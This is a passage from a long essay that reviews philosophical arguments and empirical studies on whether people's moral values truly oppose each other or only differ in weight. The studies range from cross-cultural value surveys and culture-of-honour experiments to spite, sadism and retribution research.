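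This is a good argument against thinking of opponents as aliens, but a weaker argument that their values are close together. A faint instinct for punishment doesn't give a critic of punishment any reason to vote for it. If people's opinions on immigration follow their party, their views on immigration may be weak, but their loyalty to the party may also be strong. In Alexander's dialogue, one character wants wrongdoers to suffer as an end in itself and the other doesn't, so they would still disagree after all four questions. Ozy later became less certain as well, and in *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium* came to no firm conclusion about how far people would agree if they thought everything through.

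The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a different reason why people can fight bitterly over values they share. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that people can't have many of the things they rightly value all at once. For example, complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and strict justice rules out mercy where mercy matters. These conflicts arise within one person as well as between people, so two people who value both justice and mercy may still reach opposite verdicts on the same prisoner.

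Berlin thought there were many human values, but not infinitely many, and that we can understand people whose values differ from ours because we can imagine living by those values ourselves. He supported this mostly with examples from the history of ideas, which don't show how common conflicts between values are. Even if he was right, people may be unable to resolve some disagreements. If justice and mercy can't be weighed exactly against each other, as Boot argued of some values, two people can share both, know every relevant fact, and still disagree without either having made a mistake that the other could correct.

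The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues have the most direct evidence that political opponents share values. They think everybody condemns acts to the extent that the acts seem to harm a victim, but people disagree about who is vulnerable to harm. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues tested this in eight studies of Americans. They asked people how vulnerable they thought four kinds of targets were: the environment, outsiders such as immigrants, the powerful, and the divine. The answers helped explain why liberals and conservatives disagreed about abortion, immigration, policing and other issues, and predicted what people gave to charity. Liberals saw larger differences in vulnerability between groups than conservatives did.

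In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues extended the work to twelve studies and found that these assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. Moral foundations theory, a rival account associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, holds that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give a large role to loyalty, authority and purity. Womick and colleagues object that the theory's questionnaire mainly covers authorities whom conservatives respect. They cite research in which liberals cared more about obedience when the authority was, for example, an environmentalist.

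People at the two political extremes rank groups by vulnerability in much the same order. Womick told PsyPost that both extremes saw immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives (*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*). His co-author Daniela Goya-Tocchetto concluded in Buffalo Insights, a University at Buffalo publication, that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with".

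The studies don't fully support this conclusion. How often police officers are attacked is a question of fact, but no survey could settle whether God can be a victim of sacrilege. Someone who calls a fetus highly vulnerable may be making a claim about its biology, or she may be saying that its death matters. If she means that its death matters, the study has found a disagreement about values, specifically about whose interests count. People who already condemn an act may also be quicker to see a victim in it. Womick and colleagues partly answer this worry, because in some of their experiments, changing how vulnerable a target seemed also changed people's moral judgments. But all the participants in the eight studies lived in the United States, and most of the samples weren't nationally representative.

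People can also share a concern for victims without sharing goals. Two armies can each be fighting to protect the vulnerable, with each meaning its own civilians. The theory fits the abortion dispute well, because each side can point to somebody it wants to protect, but it fits retribution badly, because the retributivist wants the murderer to suffer and doesn't need to think that this will make anyone else safer.

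### Differences that outlast the facts

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, looked for a moral disagreement that didn't come from different beliefs about the facts. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he lived among the Hopi of Arizona and asked them about right and wrong. He learned that Hopi children caught birds and played with them on strings, often breaking their legs or wings, and adults saw nothing wrong with this. Most white Americans he knew would have objected. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that animals felt no pain, or that animals would be rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. He found no such belief, and concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals.

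The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in 1997. She argued that to show that two cultures disagree about the same act, an observer first has to show that the act means the same thing in both, which is extremely hard to do from outside. A few informants also can't speak for a whole people. Caven considers objections of this kind and thinks they fail to explain the evidence away.

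On Brandt's account, Hopi adults gave a bird's pain little or no weight compared with a child's game. White Americans who objected to the game gave the pain more weight, although most of them also ate meat. If Brandt was right, the groups differed over whose interests count, or how much they count, but their values were not opposites, because he found no one who wanted birds to suffer.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) more recently looked for such a disagreement. They relied on work by the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who asked why white men in the American South killed each other over arguments more often than white men in the North did. Nisbett and Cohen attributed this to a *culture of honour*, in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose his standing. They traced it to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland. Herds are easy to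 steal, so a herdsman was safer if people believed he would retaliate.

Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues tested this in 1996 with white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the South and some from the North. Each student carried a questionnaire down a narrow corridor. A man secretly working for the experimenters insulted some of them by slamming a filing drawer, bumping them with his shoulder and calling them "asshole". He did not insult the comparison group. Observers judged that about 65% of the insulted northerners looked more amused than angry, compared with about 15% of the insulted southerners.

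In a second experiment, the researchers measured hormones in the students' saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by about 79% in insulted southerners and 42% in southerners who hadn't been insulted. In northerners it rose by between 30% and 40% whether or not they had been insulted. In a third experiment, a very large man walked straight towards the student in a corridor too narrow for both to pass. Southerners who hadn't been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners kept going until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

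Nisbett and Cohen also wrote to employers across the United States as a fictional job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters, the applicant explained that he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In others, he said he had stolen cars because he needed money. Employers in the South and West were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but no more sympathetic to the thief.

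Doris and Plakias argued that disagreement about non-moral facts does not easily explain these results. Northerners recognize insults, and southerners know that fights injure people. So the two groups might still disagree about violence even if they thought it through under ideal conditions. Philosophers call a disagreement that would persist under those conditions *radical*.

The corridor experiments are weak evidence for this. They measured anger, stress and how close the students were willing to walk to a large man, and a student can be furious at an insult without thinking it right to hit anybody. The letters come closer to measuring moral judgment, because the employers were deciding how much to hold a killing against a man. But people in the two regions may also face different facts. If a man's neighbours will despise and exploit him for ignoring an insult, he loses more by ignoring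 it than a man whose neighbours wouldn't notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics say most of the people in these studies had never examined their views on honour carefully, and might give them up if they did. Doris and his colleagues accept that their case is tentative.

The letters also show that employers in every region reacted similarly to the thief. If the regions would still disagree morally once everyone had the facts right, they probably disagree about how much a man's honour counts against another man's safety. Some southerners and northerners may hold directly opposite views on the narrower question of whether a man should answer an insult with his fists.

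Many people would point to decades-long disputes as better evidence of opposed values. In *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) describe what such disputes have in common by imagining a country, Scismoria, that is bitterly divided over a traditional practice called Treginda. No policy can satisfy both sides, because even doing nothing permits the practice. The argument continues after any vote and would continue even under ideal conditions. Feelings are intense, opinions move towards two extremes, and each side tries to stop the other from speaking. The conflict disrupts the whole society, and people can't agree on what counts as evidence or whom to trust. Lyreskog and colleagues list abortion, vaccine mandates and the circumcision of children among the real disputes that can take this form.

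Lyreskog and colleagues never say what Treginda is, and they point out that it could be trivial. In *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift described two nations at war over which end of a boiled egg to break. Such a dispute could have every feature on the list if the egg had come to stand for people's identity. Nearly all the features are also matters of degree, and the same issue can be explosive in one country and calm in another. So we can't infer from a dispute's bitterness that the two sides want opposite things for their own sake. Lyreskog and colleagues present no data, and they include "would continue under ideal conditions" in their description of these disputes without having observed it. They leave open whether the values involved really are impossible to compare, but they say that many of the disputes come down to weighing values such as liberty and well-being.

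A harder case is hostility to minorities. In 2012 Phil Goetz, a writer on the forum LessWrong, used it against Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more. Goetz claimed that most people alive believed women should not have full rights and that homosexuals should be killed or at least persecuted. He denied that more information would change this. He said opponents of gay marriage make it clear that they aren't predicting bad consequences and simply value not letting gay people marry.

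If he was right about some of these people, they differ from the Hopi and the southern employers. Someone who doesn't care about a bird's pain can give way to someone who does without giving up much. But someone who wants a minority to do badly for its own sake counts as a loss exactly what its members count as a gain. His preference is about how others live, and no fact about the minority's happiness would soften it, because their happiness is what he objects to.

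Other forum users replied that many opponents of gay marriage object because of a factual belief, that God forbids it. If there is no such God, their objection rests on a mistake. Another user pointed out that a person can support traditional roles for men and women without wishing anyone harm. Both replies are reasonable, but neither covers everyone. Some people disliked homosexuality before they had any religious reason to, and might go on disliking it after losing their faith. One test is to ask a believer what he would want if he became convinced that God had no objection. If he would then be content for gay people to marry, his opposition was instrumental, but if he would look for another reason to stop them, Goetz was probably right about him. Goetz gave no figures for how many people are like that, and we can't tell from someone's vote on gay marriage whether he is one of them.

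## What surveys show about how far people's values differ

Much of the evidence on what people around the world value comes from the questionnaires of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz identifies ten values that he thinks people in every culture recognise: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence includes being helpful, honest and loyal to the people around you, while universalism covers equality and justice for everyone, even strangers.

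Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) describes the two main contrasts, with benevolence and universalism opposite power and achievement, and conformity, security and tradition opposite self-direction and stimulation. Researchers have found roughly this arrangement in more than 70 countries.

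Values on opposite sides of the circle get in each other's way without being negations of each other. A manager who takes a promotion that a colleague deserved puts power ahead of fairness, but she doesn't have to think fairness is bad. The reverse of wanting power would be wanting to be powerless, which isn't on the circle. Two people at opposite points on the circle therefore differ in how much weight they give the same values.

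Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how nations rank Schwartz's ten basic values. People rated how important more than fifty specific values were as guiding principles in their lives. The samples were adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence came first in all three samples, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last.

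Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's average ratings with the average for the other nations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and −1 means one rises as the other falls. The correlations averaged 0.92 for the 13 adult samples, ranging from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans. They averaged 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

The main exceptions were in Africa. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African student samples had an average correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide ranking, but 0.94 with each other, so they seem to share their own ranking. Poor measurement may explain part of the gap, because in six samples, most of them from Africa or Fiji, people's answers didn't clearly separate several of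 the ten kinds of value.

All these are differences of weight, but they are between national averages, which can agree closely even when individuals don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a ranking shared by all humanity explains only a fifth of the variation in each person's ratings, and the rest is individual. The ratings of two people picked at random would then correlate at about 0.2 on average, and more than a quarter of pairs would correlate negatively. But if we averaged the ratings of 200 people in each of two countries, most of the individual differences would cancel out, and the two averages would correlate at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/200), or about 0.98. A correlation of 0.92 between nations is therefore very little evidence about whether any two people are opposed.

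### Differences between neighbours

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how similar people's values are within countries and between them. They used three datasets with different questions: one of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and two with representative samples, of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries. Values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships were important to people nearly everywhere.

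Fischer and Schwartz found that conformity was the only value that came close to the pattern expected if culture determined values, with people from the same country agreeing with each other and differing from foreigners. They also checked whether countries only appeared similar because people compared themselves with their neighbours or because nations had different habits in using rating scales, and they ruled out both explanations. Two people from different countries are therefore not much more likely to have opposite values than two people from the same country.

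Countries differ more over some specific moral questions than over these broad values. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international poll that began in 1981, they differed a good deal over religion, sexuality and outsiders, and much less over economic questions and the qualities people want in children. One question asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from "never" to "always". The answers come closer to a difference of sign than anything on Schwartz's circle. But "always justifiable" means only that homosexuality is permitted, not that people ought to be gay. People at the two ends of the scale disagree in the same way as Greta, who thinks giving to charity is forbidden, and someone who thinks it is allowed.

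### What 60 societies praise

Anthropologists have also described societies whose members never filled in a questionnaire. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used these descriptions to test a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, covering 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. They recorded whether each paragraph described any of the seven as morally good or bad.

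They found 962 such judgments, of which 961 were positive. The table gives the share of societies with at least one positive judgment, as reported in *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024).

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
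| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 15% |

The only negative case came from the Chuuk, an island people of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they found it admirable "to steal openly from others", because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anybody. But the Chuuk didn't value theft as such, since seven other paragraphs describe them as approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues think that the thief's boldness outweighed the wrong. As Isaiah Berlin would have expected, they also found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted. In half of these, helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group.

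This is good evidence that no society in the sample reverses ordinary morality, but the method made positive judgments easy to find. Coders had instructions to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. They also agreed only moderately on which paragraphs contained a judgment, and for fairness they agreed poorly at first, although they never disagreed about whether a judgment was positive or negative. The average society had evidence for between four and five of the seven behaviours, and the missing judgments are hard to interpret. People may have approved of the other behaviours without anybody writing it down, or they may not have cared.

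An ethnographer who writes that "the people" admire bravery is also describing a norm, and would probably write the same sentence even if one villager in fifty despised it.

Alfano and colleagues extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed words for honouring or violating each of the seven values, added related words from a large database of English, and removed the ones that didn't fit. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. But counting words is a poor way to look for inverted values, because passages that praise a thief and passages that condemn him both contain the word "steal". The method would probably miss another case like the Chuuk.

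These studies also don't show that people everywhere want the same things. "Helping your group" includes going to war for it, and "reciprocity" includes revenge, so two neighbouring peoples who both admire loyalty and revenge may be killing each other because of the values they share. The property rule may not protect outsiders, because the coders looked for disapproval of stealing from one's own group "at least". Fairness could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to work. If one hunter did most of the work, he and the others could all demand a fair division of the meat and want different divisions.

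### Choosing who dies

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and his team published in 2018, people played an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. They chose which of two groups the car would kill. Players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. Their strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

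That is a large difference in weight. But the game never offered the chance to save everyone, so players who spared the child weren't judging an old man's death to be good. Given that chance, nearly all of them would presumably have taken it, whatever they thought about age. The players were volunteers who found the game online, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries.

Most of the same team collected 70,000 answers from 42 countries to three older dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*). They found the same pattern of preferences in every country, though its strength varied a lot. People still gave different verdicts on the same case. Someone who won't sacrifice one person to save five opposes the choice of someone who would, though both want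 all six people to live.

### The political left and right

Moral foundations theory, Haidt's account of the political left and right, concerns differences within a country. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a paper on why American partisans dislike each other, describes these differences as a matter of how much weight each side gives to the same five concerns. On this account, liberals accuse conservatives of lacking compassion, and conservatives accuse liberals of lacking love for their country.

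The theory's standard questionnaire couldn't easily have detected opposite values. In its first part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and the lowest rating is "not at all relevant". Someone who thinks loyalty to the nation is a vice, because it makes people fight wars, can only give the same answer as someone who never thinks about it. And if Womick and colleagues are right that the authorities in the questionnaire are mostly ones conservatives respect, some of the measured difference in weight may be a disagreement about which authorities deserve respect. Liberals and conservatives may well want opposite things on that question.

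American liberals and conservatives both think their values differ more than they do. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* compared what each group values with what people think a typical member of that group values. Each side underestimated how much the other shares its values. People also exaggerated how strongly their own side holds its values, sometimes by more than their opponents did. For example, a liberal may underestimate how much conservatives care about the poor and also overestimate how much other liberals do.

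In 2024, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues tested whether Americans also misjudge their political opponents' views of acts that almost everyone condemns (*People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*). In one study, 240 Democrats and 106 Republicans marked seven acts, including homicide, embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography, as acceptable or immoral. They then said how the average member of each party would answer. On average, participants called 6.6 of the seven acts immoral and expected their own side to do the same, but they expected their opponents to condemn only 5.3.

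Cheating on a spouse produced one of the clearest gaps between what party members believe and what the other party thinks they believe. About 9% of Democrats called it acceptable, but 27% of Republicans thought the average Democrat would. About 11% of Republicans called it acceptable, but 38% of Democrats thought the average Republican would.

In a further study, Puryear and colleagues asked roughly 700 people, who matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, what percentage of each party would approve of such acts. The average estimate was 23% for the opposing party and 13% for their own. Some of the error is therefore a general tendency to overestimate how many people approve of terrible things, and about ten points of it is specific to opponents. Some participants may have just been insulting the other party. Offering half of them a 50-cent bonus for accurate estimates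 made little difference, but such a small bonus is a weak test.

The mistake was fairly easy to reduce. When people learned that one opponent condemned six of these wrongs, their estimate of the share of the opponent's party that approved of them fell from 15% to 9%. In another experiment, the share who asked to replace a teammate from the other party fell from 26% to 12%. Puryear and colleagues didn't follow people over time, so it's unclear whether these effects last.

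These survey results are a reason to distrust anyone's claim that half the country is evil, including Ozy's in 2018. They don't measure how opposed the two parties are, because the researchers chose acts that hardly anyone defends. Democrats and Republicans can agree about embezzlement and still want opposite laws on abortion. Even the few people who called an act acceptable didn't say they wanted more of it.

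### What the questionnaires can't record

Most of these studies found differences of weight and hardly any of sign, but their methods would have made differences of sign hard to detect. Schwartz's scale runs from 7, "of supreme importance", through 0, "not important", to −1, "opposed to my principles", so it has only one negative step. If one person rates power at 7 and equality at −1, and another does the reverse, the cosine between their values is (−7 − 7) / 50, or −0.28, an angle of about 106 degrees. That is as far apart as the scale can place them if each gives one of the two values a 7. They may hate what they rated −1 as strongly as they love what they rated 7, which would make them exact opposites on these two values, but the questionnaire can't record that.

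Schwartz and Bardi chose this design because people generally see values as desirable, so in early tests they made most of their distinctions among degrees of importance. That is mild evidence that few people reject many of the values on the list. But the list consists of things like loyalty and social justice, and loyalty is harder to oppose than gay marriage or the death penalty.

To remove national differences in how people use the scale, Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's ratings so that they centred on 4. This removed the scale's original zero point, so a low average for power means only that people care about it less than about other things. Averages can also hide disagreement within a country. If half the people gave tradition a 7 and the other half gave it −1, the average would be 3, the same as if everybody had given it a 3.

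Some surveys ask people to rank values or choose a few from a list. This stops people from calling everything important, but it makes opposition even harder to interpret. Suppose one person rates benevolence at 7 and power at 3, and another rates benevolence at 3 and power at 7. Their rankings are exact opposites, and the correlation between their ratings is −1. But both want more of each, so the cosine between their values is 0.72 and they would disagree about only a quarter of random choices. Two people who each hate what the other loves would give the same pair of rankings, so rankings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

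None of the questionnaires separates terminal values from instrumental ones. One person may rate wealth highly because it keeps her children safe, and another because he likes being rich. People may also report what they think they ought to value. *What Kinds of Value Motives* distinguishes personal values from prescriptive ones, which reflect what a culture expects, and a rating of importance can mix the two. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings predict behaviour, such as how people vote and what they buy, and that in Finland and Israel, people eager to look good didn't give systematically different ratings. This suggests that the answers are sincere, but it doesn't show that people want these things for their own sake, since someone who wanted money only for her children would also shop and vote accordingly.

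### How to look for exact opposites

To find a strict negation, researchers would have to study individuals, ask about outcomes instead of words, and include gambles. They could start with a dozen possible events that don't affect the respondent personally. A murderer might serve twenty years instead of five, a stranger's child might recover from an illness, or a million people might convert to a certain religion. Each description would have to state the relevant facts, for example that the longer sentence deters nobody. Otherwise two people could make opposite choices only because they expected different consequences.

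Each person would first pick the best and worst of the twelve events. For each of the other ten, the researchers would offer a choice between that event for certain and a gamble between the person's best and worst, and adjust the odds after each answer. Six choices are enough to find, to within about two percentage points, the odds at which the person has no preference, so each person would make about sixty choices. The result would be a utility function like Anna's, with the worst event at 0 and the best at 1.

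A computer could then compare everyone with everyone else. Two people can be exact opposites only if each one's best event is the other's worst and their two numbers for every other event add up to 1. If the numbers for an event don't add up to 1, the difference is the width of the range of gambles on which the two people agree. Suppose Anna rates five years in prison at 0.7, and another judge, whose preferences are otherwise the reverse of hers, rates it at 0.35. Anna prefers the five years to any retrial with less than a 70% chance of twenty years. The other judge prefers them to any retrial with more than a 65% chance. Between 65% and 70%, both choose the five years, so they are close to being exact opposites but not quite.

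A sample of 5,000 people contains about 12.5 million pairs, so some pairs can look like opposites by chance. If everyone answered ten two-way questions by tossing a coin, about 12,000 pairs would disagree on all ten. The researchers would need to bring back the most opposed pairs and ask them new questions chosen to find any agreement. They should also repeat some questions, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If a pair disagreed on all 100 new choices, and those choices were a random selection, the researchers could be 95% confident that the two would agree on no more than about 3% of similar choices. No number of answers could bring that limit to zero, so the study could never prove that two people's values are exact opposites, although it could show that they aren't.

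The choice of events would matter more than the number of questions. A survey that asked only about abortion, guns and immigration would find many pairs of people with exactly opposite rankings. The list also needs events on which nearly everybody seems to agree, such as the child's recovery, because two people who are opposed on everything else are most likely to agree about those. Hypothetical answers have no consequences, so the researchers could make some of the choices real by giving money to campaigns on either side of an issue, or to a hospital.

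People like Dora refuse every gamble that puts a sacred value at risk, so the researchers would have to compare their choices directly instead of turning them into numbers.

People with the rarest values are the hardest for surveys to find. If one person in 10,000 wants strangers to suffer, a random sample of 5,000 has only about a 40% chance of including one. Researchers would have to look for such people deliberately, for instance among violent offenders or members of extremist groups, or use experiments on spite to identify candidates. Ordinary samples would still be worth collecting because they would show how many people have values that are close to opposite.

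## Values that want what others most want to avoid

Researchers can test for spite by letting people pay to make a stranger poorer. The payer gains no money, so neither a purely selfish person nor a kind person would do it.

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment with 116 people, most of them students, at the University of Warwick. They played in groups of four, hidden from each other by screens, and first built up money by betting against a computer. Two players in each group also got larger stakes and a gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. These players ended up with about £11 each, and the others with about £6. Any player could then pay to destroy another's money, at a price of 2p to 25p per pound, depending on the session.

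Nearly two-thirds of the players destroyed somebody's money, and the average player lost almost half of what they had. A price of 25p reduced the amounts destroyed but had no clear effect on how many players destroyed money, though Zizzo and Oswald had expected it to deter most people.

Many players had a motive other than malice. The unlucky ones mainly targeted the gifts, which the lucky ones had done nothing to earn. Some lucky players expected this and struck first. One of them wrote, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players". In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo later ran a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so there was no point in striking first. Almost half the players still burned money, so fear can't explain all of the burning.

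Suppose a man pays 25p to destroy £1 of a stranger's money. He must dislike her having that pound at least as much as he would dislike losing 25p. If she cares only about her own money, and we draw each person's values as an arrow on a graph with his money on one axis and hers on the other, the angle between the arrows is at least 104 degrees. It would be 90 degrees if he were indifferent to her money. Her exact opposite, at 180 degrees, would care nothing for his own money and would give up all of it to destroy a penny of hers.

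*The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) reports an experiment that removed the unfairness by giving two players equal money on average. Over several rounds, each could destroy the other's money for free. Players did so in 8.5% of decisions when the victim could tell what they had done, and in almost 40% when they could hide it because a computer also destroyed money at random.

These players could still be acting out of fear or revenge, because each could hurt the other. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments in which only one player can do harm. In a game where a player could permanently disable a rival, 78% attacked when the rival was armed, and none did when the rival was helpless. In a simpler game, about half attacked an armed rival and 4% attacked a helpless one. Two other experiments with helpless victims found higher rates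 of destruction, 15.5% and about 11%.

The 11% came from an online study in which more than 400 Americans could reduce a stranger's income at no cost to themselves. Those who reduced it gave the stranger's income a negative weight, but that weight could be tiny because the choice cost them nothing. Boredom might be enough to explain it, since players in another experiment destroyed much less when they had something else to do.

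The wish to destroy also seems easy to remove. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, 22% of players destroyed money, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. In Namibia, 16% of the herders who destroyed a partner's money had also given more than most to a common fund. People would be unlikely to behave like this if they wanted strangers to do badly as firmly as they want their friends to do well.

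In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' money in about 30% of cases. They found no sign that journals had favoured studies with more destruction. But their average includes experiments with unfair gifts, frightened players and long feuds, so it is a poor measure of how many people want strangers to lose money for its own sake. The experiments with helpless victims are better evidence, and in those the share of people who destroyed money ranged from zero to about one in six.

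### Punishing people who help

Some people pay to hurt those who have just helped them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds of a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project, and every token contributed earned 0.4 tokens for each of the four. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did best by contributing nothing. In one version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend a token to take three from one of them.

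In every city, players punished those who contributed less than they did. Some also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Students in Boston and Melbourne rarely did this, but it was common in Muscat and Athens, and in some cities players treated generous people as harshly as selfish ones. Groups cooperated less in cities where this kind of punishment was more common. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of players' tokens, depending on the city.

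Revenge explains part of this. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess it was the generous ones. Those who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous players more in the next. Herrmann and colleagues found this pattern clearly in seven of the 16 cities and weakly or not at all in the rest. They also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law.

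A player who takes three tokens from a generous woman wants her to be worse off, but he shares her interest in the project's success. He earns 0.4 tokens from every token she pays in, so he would lose money if his attack made her stop contributing.

### Cruelty

Cruelty is a wish for someone to suffer, and losing a few pounds isn't suffering. In *Understanding Sadism*, Buhler (2025) defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, at least in some circumstances. He separates it from behaviour that only looks sadistic. A man who enjoys a bullfight may admire the spectacle and give the bull's pain no weight, much as Brandt thought Hopi adults did with the birds.

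In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tried to observe cruelty in the laboratory. They asked 71 psychology students to choose between killing live bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three woodlice named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier protected the bugs, but the machine made a crunching sound.

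About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and as many chose to help kill them. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire, with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", were more likely to choose killing. Among the high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did something else. But the students had chosen their own jobs, and Buckels and colleagues measured their mood only at the end, so we can't tell whether killing made them happier. The researchers also made all four jobs unpleasant, because most people would have taken a pleasant one.

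In a second study, 71 students played a computer game against an opponent who didn't exist. Whenever they won a round, they could blast the opponent with loud noise, though the opponent never chose to blast them. Students who scored high on sadism used stronger blasts, but so did those who scored high on psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness and impulsiveness. Some students had to count letters in a page of nonsense before each blast, and Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

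The result behind this conclusion is weak. After adjusting for gender and other dark traits, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. It is also unclear whether the sadism questionnaires measure a trait separate from psychopathy. *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant* (Blötner, Spormann and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study that had found an almost perfect correlation between what short sadism and psychopathy scales measure. FORRT's *The next distinction without a difference*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the repeat as successful.

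A callous person and a cruel person have different values. A callous person will hurt someone to get something else and doesn't care if they suffer, while a cruel person would be disappointed if the victim felt nothing. A newer questionnaire, in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, may separate the two better. People who scored high on its measure of sadistic pleasure were more willing to hurt someone in imaginary situations, even after the researchers controlled for empathy. This is evidence that some people wish to harm others and aren't just indifferent to their suffering, though it comes only from answers to hypothetical questions.

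*Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports mild sadism in about 7% of student samples and notes that people may hide it. It also estimates that 2–5% of people get sexual satisfaction from inflicting pain, but if the partner wants the pain, the two people don't want opposite things.

In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), the political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux studied what looks like a wish to harm everybody. They asked Americans how strongly they agreed that, for example, society should be burned to the ground. Across eight studies, people who agreed more were also more willing to share hostile political rumours. The researchers think that such people crave status, feel shut out, and hope to rise if the existing order collapses. If so, they want destruction mainly as a means to status, and would lose interest if it left them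 at the bottom again. Agreeing with a survey statement is also easy, and people who answer carelessly or as a joke make rare opinions look more common than they are.

### Suffering that people think is deserved

Buhler's definition of sadism includes people who want someone to suffer only because they think that person deserves it. Many retributivists would reject the label, but the definition covers those who think a guilty person's pain is good in itself.

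Some evidence suggests that people want wrongdoers to suffer, and not only for practical reasons. Buhler quotes a research review reporting that people deciding on a punishment pay more attention to whether it fits the crime than to whether it will prevent other crimes. In economic games, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

Retributivists think suffering is good only when it falls on wrongdoers, and only up to the amount they deserve. Suppose a thief deserves one year in prison. A retributivist prefers that he serve the year, while a critic who thinks suffering is always bad prefers that he serve no time. But both prefer one year to ten, because the retributivist thinks the other nine would be undeserved. Both would also rather that an innocent man went free.

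We can measure how far apart this leaves them by treating each person in the world as a dimension. Suppose the critic gives everyone's suffering the same negative weight, and the retributivist differs only in giving the suffering of the guilty a positive weight of the same size. If a share d of the population is guilty, the cosine between the two value systems is 1 − 2d. If 1% are guilty, the cosine is 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. This exaggerates the difference, because it ignores the limit on how much suffering anyone deserves.

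The doctrine of hell can remove both restrictions. If punishment is eternal, no amount is too much, and Augustine thought that more people would be damned than saved. If 60% of people deserve hell, the cosine between the believer's values and the critic's is −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. Their values would be near-opposites only if 95% of people deserved hell.

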